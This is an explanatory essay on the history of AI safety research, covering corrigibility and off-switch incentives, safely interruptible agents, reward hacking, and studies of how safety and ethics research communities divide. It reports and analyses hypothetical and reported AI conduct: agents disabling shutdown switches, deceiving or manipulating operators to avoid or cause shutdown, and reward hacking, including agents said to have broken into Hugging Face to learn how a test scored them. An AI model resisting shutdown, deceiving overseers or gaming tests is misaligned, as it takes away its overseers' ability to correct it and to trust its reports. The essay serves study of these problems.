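The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that studies large-scale risks, held a conference on AI in January 2015. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) listed research they considered worthwhile, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the list. The three were unsure what kind of system people would eventually build. Their short-term priorities included unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving car crashes. Their long-term priorities were for systems that might learn as broadly as humans and outperform them at most cognitive tasks.

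For computer science they used the same four headings in both lists:

| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: did I build the system right? | Prove that a self-driving car's software meets its requirements | Verify a system that repeatedly modifies itself |
| Validity: did I build the right system? | Notice that the requirements themselves are wrong | Predict how learned human concepts will carry over to radically new situations |
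| Security | Stop outsiders from manipulating the system | Contain a system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control: if I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Hand control of a car back to its driver | Build a system that doesn't try to avoid shutdown |

In the first two rows, the long-term problem is mostly a harder version of the short-term one. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, that empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Bostrom's AI that paralyses people's faces into grins has the same fault, with much worse consequences. In the other two rows, the long-term system may be working against the people in charge of it, whereas in the short-term case a driver may be too slow to take the wheel but the car does not resist her.

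Russell and colleagues thought a non-negligible probability of human-level AI was enough to justify a modest investment in long-term research, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. They did not claim that human-level AI was likely. They also quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers who were sceptical of an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on understanding and verifying complex systems.

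### A cleaning robot instead of a superintelligence

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They assumed that future systems would grow out of the machine learning of the day, especially reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They expected these agents to become more autonomous and to work in more complicated surroundings. They described five problems using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

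- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it must learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones, although it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways to mop, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
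- Distributional shift: what it learned in the office may be dangerous in a factory.

The first two problems come from a badly chosen objective. In the third, people can recognise what they want, but checking every case would take too much work. In the last two, the objective may be right, but the robot causes harm while learning or has learned from the wrong examples.

Amodei and colleagues chose these problems because researchers could already experiment on them. Public discussion had concentrated on superintelligence, but they thought this focus was unnecessary and likely to make the debate "unnecessarily speculative". They still expected these problems to become more important as AI became more capable. Because their example was a cleaning robot, people who disagreed about superintelligence could work on the same problems.

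The problems were still hard to solve. Somebody had to list what Weld and Etzioni's agent must not disturb, and nobody can list everything. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for any change to its surroundings, but the robot would then try to prevent other people's changes too. They could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box and suddenly stops.

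They also considered penalising the robot for having influence over its surroundings. One standard measure counts how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. By this measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for very little, because it is either pressed or not. The penalty might also lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

Amodei and colleagues' list barely covers agents that resist their operators. It mentions shutdown in a parenthesis, as an interesting problem in its own right. Other writers later criticised the list for different omissions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the listed problems with real cases and looks for aspects that the framework misses.

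### Prosaic AI

Paul Christiano, one of the paper's co-authors, combined its view of the technology with Bostrom's view of the danger. In November 2016 he argued that people might build "prosaic" AGI by applying more computing power and data to existing methods, without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He put the chance of this above 10% and thought most alignment research should therefore focus on such systems.

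The central problem, he said, was that reinforcement learning can train a system to maximise something easy to measure, such as profit, but nobody knew how to use it to make a system pursue what people actually want. His example was an automated company that maximises its profit. Laws and shareholders can keep such companies useful while they are weak, but the companies might eventually manipulate governments and become more powerful than their owners or the police.

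His main reason for starting early was that researchers already knew enough to guess what such a system would look like. If their best guess had a 50% chance of being right, they would make at least half as much expected progress by working on it as they would if they knew the answer. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research was about ten times as valuable if powerful AI was less than 15 years away, and he thought prosaic methods were more likely in that case.

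Some researchers at MIRI thought that nobody could align a prosaic AGI. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that no solution exists. If they could show it, that would be extremely important to know, because people would then have to agree not to build such systems. He and MIRI also had different standards of success. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano only wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them.

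### The off switch as a problem of incentives

Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments imply that a capable agent may resist being switched off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would only have to take control of the detonator, or of the person, before it misbehaved. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

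In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) tried to work out what this would require. They wanted an agent that does its normal job but shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button. It must not try to prevent this or cause anyone to press the button, and any machines it builds must obey the button too. They noted that a simple program will stop when told to, and that the difficulty begins only when a system is general and autonomous enough to think of disabling the button or deceiving the person who might press it.

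Suppose that continuing to work is worth 10 to the agent, that it would cost the agent 1 to disable the switch, and that it would also cost 1 to trick someone into using it. Suppose the agent also thinks that, if it does neither, there is a 20% chance of someone switching it off. Its choice then depends on how much it values being shut down:

| Value of shutdown | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Cause its own shutdown |
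|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | **9** | −1 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 9 | **11** |

If shutdown is worth 0, the agent disables the switch. If it is worth 12, the agent tries to get itself shut down, possibly by doing something frightening. Soares and colleagues proved that these problems arise generally when the value is too low or too high.

With these numbers, any value between 5 and 11.25 works, so the designers have plenty of room for error. But if a cleverer agent finds ways to disable the switch or trick people at a loss of only 0.1, the value must lie between 9.5 and about 10.1. A value that used to be right can also become much too low, for example if the agent wins a lottery and can suddenly achieve far more by continuing.

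The obvious fix is to adjust the value of shutdown automatically. Soares and colleagues analysed a version of Armstrong's method, which adds a correction to the agent's reward if someone presses the button:

correction = (expected value if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutdown)

Whatever the agent does first, it now expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any value to change the chance of a press. If someone presses the button, it shuts down.

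This still leaves two problems. For example, an agent writing software to control cranes on a building site won't accept any inconvenience to make the cranes obey the button, because the correction fully compensates it for whatever goes wrong during a shutdown.

The other problem appears if the agent will gain 10 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the expected value without a press rises to 10. The correction gives the agent the same value after a press, so it builds the arm, as if promising to shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news.

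Soares and colleagues also rejected a simple penalty for deception, because the agent would still have reason to look for forms of deception the penalty did not cover. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerator. They concluded that the problem remained wide open. They said they were studying the button as a simple model of correction and did not intend to fit one to a real machine.

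### The off switch as a problem of training

A year later Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked a narrower question about machines that learn. Their paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its operators have accidentally taught it to avoid the situations in which they interrupt it, even though it hasn't tried to escape control.

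Orseau and Armstrong wanted robots to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. They first treated an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. In their warehouse example, the interruption signal would make the robot walk inside as though it had chosen to.

Orseau and Armstrong then compared two common learning methods. Both estimate the value of each action in each situation and update that estimate partly from what happens next. For the update, Sarsa uses the action the robot takes next, even if an operator forced it. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest current estimate. A forced return to the warehouse therefore lowers Sarsa's estimate of the value of going outside, but not Q-learning's. They proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safe too.

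The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so operators can't always interrupt it at the same point early in training. They can do so more and more reliably as training goes on. Orseau and Armstrong proved a similar result for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They presented this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligence must resist being switched off.

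It shows that "must" was too strong. But Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have given the agent a correct reward function, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a switch mainly in case the designers got the goal wrong. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no particular reason to keep the switch working, so the problem of the cranes remains. Still, Orseau and Armstrong had proved something about algorithms that people were using. MIRI claimed the work for its own agenda, and its *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes it as research on error-tolerant design.

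Researchers could now also test the problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, includes a small simulated world in which an agent can disable its off switch by taking a longer route to its goal. The extra steps correspond to the cost of 1 in the earlier example. An agent that uses Q-learning should ignore the switch, but one that uses policy gradients, another common method, may learn to disable it.

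In the theoretical work, Goldstein's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) deliberately chose the case in which the agent values shutdown most. If such an AI escaped control, it would switch itself off instead of hurting anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that it might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this risk less serious than they did, partly because an AI that can reach its own shutdown button will press it.

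### What "AGI safety" covered by 2018

In their 2018 review of AGI safety, Everitt and colleagues compared several organisations' agendas and found that many of the problems overlapped under different names. For example, MIRI's "error tolerance" was closely related to DeepMind's "safe interruptibility". They grouped the cleaning robot's side effects and reward hacking with Bostrom's worries about a superintelligence's goals, under value specification. They also listed safe exploration and distributional shift as AGI safety problems, although Amodei and colleagues had introduced both without mentioning AGI.

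Everitt and colleagues described the later agendas as attempts to turn "lofty" problems about AGI into concrete problems in machine learning. MIRI made one such attempt itself in Taylor et al. (2016), which listed eight research areas. Many of these already interested other machine-learning researchers, but Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work for much more capable systems. Everitt and colleagues thought the connection to AGI had "all but vanished" in a 2017 agenda from Berkeley. Only the Future of Life Institute's priorities covered the legal, economic and military consequences of AGI.

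Some problems remained specific to capable agents. For example, an AGI might create other agents to help with its work, and these might keep running after it had shut down. If they created more agents, they could spread like a disease. Everitt and colleagues said that such problems had received less attention than those that appeared in several agendas.

### A fault in the standard method

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that the loss of control would follow from the usual way of building AI. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective and make it as good as possible at achieving that objective. If they leave something out, a more capable machine will do more damage. Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought this method was wrong even for present-day systems. He suggested that algorithms which choose social media posts to get more clicks may have learned to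 change users' preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict. Those algorithms are narrow, so his example does not depend on superintelligence.

Russell proposed that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them from what people do. This design gives the machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2. Waiting for the owner to decide has an expected value of 6, because the owner knows whether the plan is good and will switch the robot off if it is bad.

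This works only if the robot trusts the owner's judgment. If the owner makes the wrong decision more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by ignoring her. If the robot becomes 90% sure of its plan, that threshold falls to 10%. A very confident robot could therefore have the same reason to disable its off switch as one with a fixed goal.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a different objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The mistake is in the instruction, and the AI is uncertain only about what satisfies people. Russell's machine could accept correction about anything it was uncertain of, but its designers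 would still have to choose the right way for it to learn from people.

### What became of the agendas

MIRI made progress on some of its problems. Everitt and colleagues praised an "impressive" theory of logical uncertainty by Garrabrant and colleagues, which avoids some of the logical obstacles to an agent's reasoning about improved versions of itself. But MIRI did not produce a method for building an aligned superintelligence. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Christiano had said that people would have to rely on such agreements if alignment proved infeasible, though MIRI came to support one without a proof that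 alignment was infeasible.

Christiano's assumption about the technology has held up much better, since today's general-purpose models came largely from training bigger neural networks on more data. He later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, and was at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him. The older agendas had also begun to merge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) draws on all four and addresses how to create agents that behave as their users intend, a question that applies equally to a shopping assistant and a superintelligence.

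The list of problems in *Concrete Problems* also lasted. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used it, along with its cleaning robot example, to introduce AI safety, though it noted that later researchers had widened the subject to include monitoring and effects on society. Reward hacking, which is on the list, has become a practical concern for companies that train agents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 seem to have been trying to find out how a test scored them. This is similar to the cleaning robot hiding from people who might show it more mess.

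*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest successor to the open letter's priorities. Russell and Tegmark were on its steering committee, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. It still has sections on verification and control, but it no longer separates short-term from long-term research. Its policy priorities include AI-generated sexual images, the effects of chatbots on mental health, and loss of control. The companion report on AI agents makes interruptibility one of ten principles for managing their risks, so the ability to switch an agent off is now part of ordinary advice to companies that use agents.

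### What the separation made possible and what it delayed

The separation gave a few people a reason to study resistance to correction before any machine was capable of it. Engineers working on the systems of 2015 had no practical need to study it because, as Soares and colleagues acknowledged, people could simply stop and change those systems. Their work soon reached people with other interests. Russell and colleagues cited it in their research priorities, and Armstrong helped turn it into a result about existing learning algorithms within about a year.

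It is harder to show what the separation delayed. MIRI preferred neglected problems, which kept it away from the largest group of people who knew how to build and test learning systems, and it did not publish its own machine-learning agenda until 2016. If Christiano was right that alignment was already almost as easy to study as it would be once prosaic AGI existed, researchers could have started experiments earlier. But the agents of 2014 could play simple video games and little else. Experiments on them could have shown how a reward goes wrong, as the gridworlds later did, but not whether a system that understood its operators would try to mislead them.

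Amodei and colleagues may also have delayed work on agents that resist or deceive. By leaving extreme scenarios out of the argument, they made safety research acceptable to more people but gave those people little reason to study such agents. Casper and colleagues now describe AI behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing. They also report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that people could not safely delegate this kind of work until they knew how to build a system with no reason to deceive them.

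## Did money, people and papers divide along the same line?

By 2018, researchers who worried about AGI and researchers who worried about ordinary learning systems were studying many of the same problems. They may still have formed separate communities, with different colleagues, funders and beliefs. Several studies have tried to measure this, but most research on published papers compares AI safety with AI ethics, the study of bias, accountability and other effects of AI on society. That division is close to the one between AGI and narrow AI but not identical, because an engineer who protects an image classifier from attack works on safety and may have no interest in AGI.

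### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers on other subjects. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers matched only safety terms, 46% matched only ethics terms, and 9.5% matched both.

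Roytburg and Miller then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. If authors had chosen partners at random from two groups of similar size, the figure would have been about half. The separation looks less stark when each group is counted on its own. More than a quarter of safety authors' collaborations, and nearly a third of ethics authors', were with people outside their group. These shares are higher than the overall 16.9% because a collaboration between the groups counts once in the total but is included in both groups' shares.

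The way Roytburg and Miller labelled authors also makes some separation inevitable. An author is purely "safety" only if all their papers matched safety terms alone. A joint paper counts towards both authors' labels, so a pure safety author can never have written with a pure ethics author. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions in which they shuffled the labels among authors, and the real one was clearly more divided. But co-authors' labels are partly alike because they share papers, and shuffling removes that likeness too. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then relabel the authors.

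Just over half of the authors in the network had mixed records. This may be weak evidence about their interests, because "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single phrase could match both.

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many co-author links separated one researcher from another. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. However, only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were that close, so ethics researchers were slightly further from each other than from safety researchers. Safety researchers were the most closely connected to each other, with 23.6% of pairs within five links.

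Almost any two groups in this network would depend on the same few people to connect them. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two sides, which made the links seem fragile to Roytburg and Miller. But the figure was still 86.4% when the labels showing each author's side were shuffled.

The study is good evidence that safety researchers and ethics researchers tend to collaborate within their own groups, though the 83.1% figure probably overstates how much. It is weaker evidence about AGI because its safety terms include "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem" but also "jailbreaking", "interpretability" and "out-of-distribution", which researchers use about all kinds of AI systems.

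### What counts as a safety paper

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) asked in *AI Safety for Everyone* what researchers who write about safety study. In November 2023 they searched two large indexes, mostly of peer-reviewed work, for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added more by following references from 11 influential papers. Of the 2,783 papers they found, they kept 383 that were mainly about AI, gave a clear need for safe AI as a motive, and had lessons beyond a single application.

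Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including work on corrigibility, self-modifying agents and, in a few papers, superintelligence. The two researchers concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering and that people should not equate it with preventing existential risk.

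Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms made this result likely. In statistics and machine learning, "robust" often means that a method tolerates bad data, so a search for the word will find many papers about bad data. They did check that each paper had a safety motive, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the result. But they largely left out preprints and did not cover forums such as LessWrong. Much of the work on the control problem appeared in these places, which they acknowledge are central to some safety communities. Their review shows that plenty of safety research has no connection with superintelligence, but it can't measure how much research on superintelligence there is.

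The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, identified safety research using a definition instead of a few search terms. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as aiming to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. Staff labelled articles by this definition, and ETO trained a classifier to reproduce their labels. Removing racial bias from a loan-scoring model counts, because the model's designers presumably did not intend it to discriminate illegally. Research agendas ordinarily don't count, which would exclude MIRI's 2014 agenda and the Future of Life Institute's 2015 priorities.

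With this broad definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The annual number rose by 312% over that period, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research.

A narrower count gives a very different result. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, based on its title and abstract. It counted fairness and reliability separately from safety. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only 215 papers from 2019 to 2023 were classified as safety.

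| Source | What counted as safety | Where the papers came from | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Gap!* | Safety terms and no ethics terms | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | "Safe", "robust" or "align", with a safety motive | Mostly peer-reviewed work, to November 2023 | 383 |
| ETO | AI doing its intended job with few side effects | English-language articles, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 |
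| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Risks from advanced AI, without fairness or reliability | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 |

The totals differ partly because the researchers searched different collections, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of the definitions. The lists of leading organisations show that effect more clearly. Google and Microsoft lead the companies in ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024. The German engineering company Robert Bosch is eighth, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten. In the narrower conference count, OpenAI staff appear on 74 papers and Anthropic staff on 51.

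Researchers can also choose papers by who wrote them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends an existing collection with safety papers from 35 laboratories and some individual authors. This method finds work that doesn't use the expected words, but it favours people who already have a reputation for safety. If researchers use such a collection to measure how far apart communities are, some of the separation they find may come from how they chose the papers.

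Even the narrow count includes few papers about machines that resist control. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers. Scheming and deception account for 34, agent foundations for 27, and "control", in its newer sense of keeping a system safe even if its goals are bad, for 9. The last three categories together make up 3% of the total. Some of the other work, especially on supervising systems more capable than people, is also relevant to Bostrom's problem, and many researchers publish outside conferences. But most of the safety research that reviewers at these conferences accept can be understood without knowing about the treacherous turn.

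### Who paid

The first large grant programme in this area funded work on both problems. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk. One grant went to MIRI for work on aligning superintelligent systems, and the largest went to an AI policy centre led by Bostrom. Others paid for research on AI systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control of weapons. The institute's research priorities also covered both short-term and long-term problems.

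Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, has concentrated more on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers in the conference count. The next two charitable funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8. Acknowledgements are a poor measure of money, because they don't give amounts and researchers may not mention a grant that went to their employer. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, so a funder known for its concern about catastrophe has also supported one of the broadest counts of safety research.

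Still, 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers in the conference count. The share connected with any of the safety organisations or funders on the researchers' list has also fallen. It was 5 papers out of 9 in 2019 and 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve). The number of papers connected with the list grew 30-fold, while the number of other papers rose from 4 to 804. The researchers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to change this pattern.

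A community with its own funders probably did a large part of the early work, although this is based on only nine papers. Other researchers wrote most of the later papers, and the count does not show whether they took up safety because of that community's arguments, because language models had made the problems practical, or because the subject had become fashionable.

### How many people

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers were doing technical AI safety work and 500 were doing policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

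These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Some of the growth since 2022 comes from adding organisations he had previously left out. His figures for earlier years assume that every organisation has always been its present size, so he counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were working on existential risk from AI at the time, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

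The boundary of the field is uncertain here too. McAleese's non-technical list includes Pause AI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful systems, but also the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study how AI already affects people. He estimated what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the result for the broader groups, he said he might have put some fractions too high.

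Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose conference papers matched only safety terms, about 16 times McAleese's figure for technical staff. Part of the gap arises because someone who wrote one safety paper in six years counts as one author but adds almost nothing to a total of full-time equivalents. The rest suggests that the organisations usually meant by "the AI safety field" employ a small minority of those who publish on the subject.

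### What AI researchers believe

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed authors from machine-learning conferences. It showed some of them Stuart Russell's argument about the danger of highly capable systems with badly chosen objectives. About 70% thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but about 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. In the group's 2023 survey, more than half considered the problem very important or among the most important in the field.

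Many researchers in 2016 thus accepted that the problem was real but doubted that it was urgent. Asking only whether experts "take AI risk seriously" would miss this difference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites another AI Impacts result, that roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from progress in AI.

Field surveyed experts to learn the reasons for such disagreements. The survey was emailed to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and 111 experts responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

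| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
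| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |

Field concluded that experts see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Those who see a tool tend to think that the risks are overstated, that AIs will have no goals of their own and that people can turn them off. Those who see an agent expect it to develop a drive to survive, and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction between ordinary machines and agents that might resist correction.

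Field inferred the two camps from answers that tended, loosely, to go together; respondents did not choose a camp themselves. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both, although the two statements belong to opposite camps. These views are compatible, because a person can think that a risk deserves attention and that others exaggerate it.

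Safety researchers disagreed most strongly with the claim that people can always turn AIs off, averaging 1.29 compared with 2.93 for academics. But all nine of the safety group's averages are multiples of one seventh, so the group probably had only seven people. Most of them also came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field warns that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer.

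Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew less about safety research were more likely to see AI as a tool. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

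The correlations are too weak to support much of that explanation. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The influence may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each participant a short text: Russell's summary of the alignment problem, a vivid scenario of the near future, an older warning about technology in general, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants then rated the statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect, and strongly contrasting texts produced similar responses. The test was weak, because participants read for only a few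 minutes, while Bostrom needed a book to set out the argument, and only 87 people reached the final part. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that experts change camps once they hear the case.

### Did the framing cause the division?

The best evidence that money, people and papers divided along the same line comes from *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the AI safety community. Ahmed and colleagues trace how the ideas of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), existential risk and AI safety brought several groups together. They describe how the community develops and spreads these ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Someone might read about the control problem on a forum, be advised to work on it and enter a competition for the best new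 solution without joining a university department.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports an ethnographic study, based on close observation of the community rather than counts of its papers. The study found close networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a danger that members would all come to think alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual community, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

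This account fits the co-authorship data, in which safety researchers were closer to one another than ethics researchers were. It also explains how a belief about superintelligence could lead to separate institutions. People who thought the problem was different from ordinary safety, and that universities were neglecting it, had a reason to found and fund organisations for it. But an ethnography of one community can't show that its members would have worked with ethics researchers if they had believed something else.

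*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes AI safety and fair machine learning as communities with no common origin. Concern about fairness grew out of research on data mining, legal work on discrimination, and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that courts used before trial. AI safety grew out of the fear that machines would become too capable to control. Fairness researchers had their own conference by the late 2010s, while AI safety still had no independent conference in 2021. Bostrom's argument did not split these communities, because they had never been one. They also needed different skills, since a person who can prove a theorem about shutdown buttons may know nothing about discrimination law.

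The papers Roytburg and Miller studied also date only from 2020 onward, six years after *Superintelligence*, so they can't show whether the groups moved apart after the book or had always been apart. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as companies began using machine learning widely. That wider use would have drawn more people into both fields whatever Bostrom had written.

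The framing very probably helped to create a small community with its own organisations and its own main funder, since the founders and the funder gave it as their reason. The data do not show that it caused the wider separation between safety and ethics research, which had other sources and would probably exist without it. Safety research has since spread well beyond the original community. *Studying People to Study AI* says that it expanded in response to criticism to include technical work on governance and the system safety tradition of engineers such as Leveson.

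## Is it a mistake to treat the two as separate problems?

Some critics think two groups of researchers are working separately on what is really one problem. They see the control problem as either ordinary AI safety with higher stakes or a distraction from it. They disagree with one another almost as much as with Bostrom, because some expect machines far more capable than people and others think it is foolish to plan for them.

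### Could people learn safety along the way?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Bostrom's institute, Drexler (2019) argued that writers on the control problem had pictured advanced AI as a mind, a single agent pursuing a goal, while engineers were building products that perform tasks for customers. He expected engineers to continue this way until AI services covered nearly every task people wanted done, including developing new services. He called this prospect comprehensive AI services. Together, the services would be as general as any AGI without any single service having to be.

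Drexler used translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and remain safe. Translating well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, but a translation program uses that knowledge only to turn one text into another within a limited time, and then stops. He argued against Bostrom from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. If the thesis is true, superhuman intelligence can be combined with the goal of translating a contract by noon. Trying to acquire resources or avoid being switched off would only make the program worse at this task. On this account, instrumental convergence applies to agents whose goals reach indefinitely far into the future, and engineers can provide very general services without building such agents.

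Drexler redescribed the intelligence explosion in the same way. Where Good had imagined a machine designing a better machine, Drexler imagined people automating AI research one part at a time, so that progress would accelerate without any system rewriting itself. Along the way, they would encounter and study many troublesome but not catastrophic failures. By the time anyone could build a dangerous self-improving agent, others would already have superintelligent security services able to restrain it.

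Drexler still saw dangers in such a world. The services could help criminals, or help somebody build a dangerous agent. Organisations that used them might seek power in the way Bostrom feared machines would. He also left open under what conditions a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent.

Christiano also expected people to learn from experience, but his argument doesn't depend on services. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The economy now takes more than twenty years to double, and doubling in four would require growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" scenario would be faster than anything in history. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one and people will put it to use,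 so a sudden leap could happen only if the slightly worse one were almost useless.

People who expect a leap often cite chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who have never built anything like our technology. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technological skill, so this skill could appear abruptly as a by-product of other changes. But companies select AI systems for usefulness at every step.

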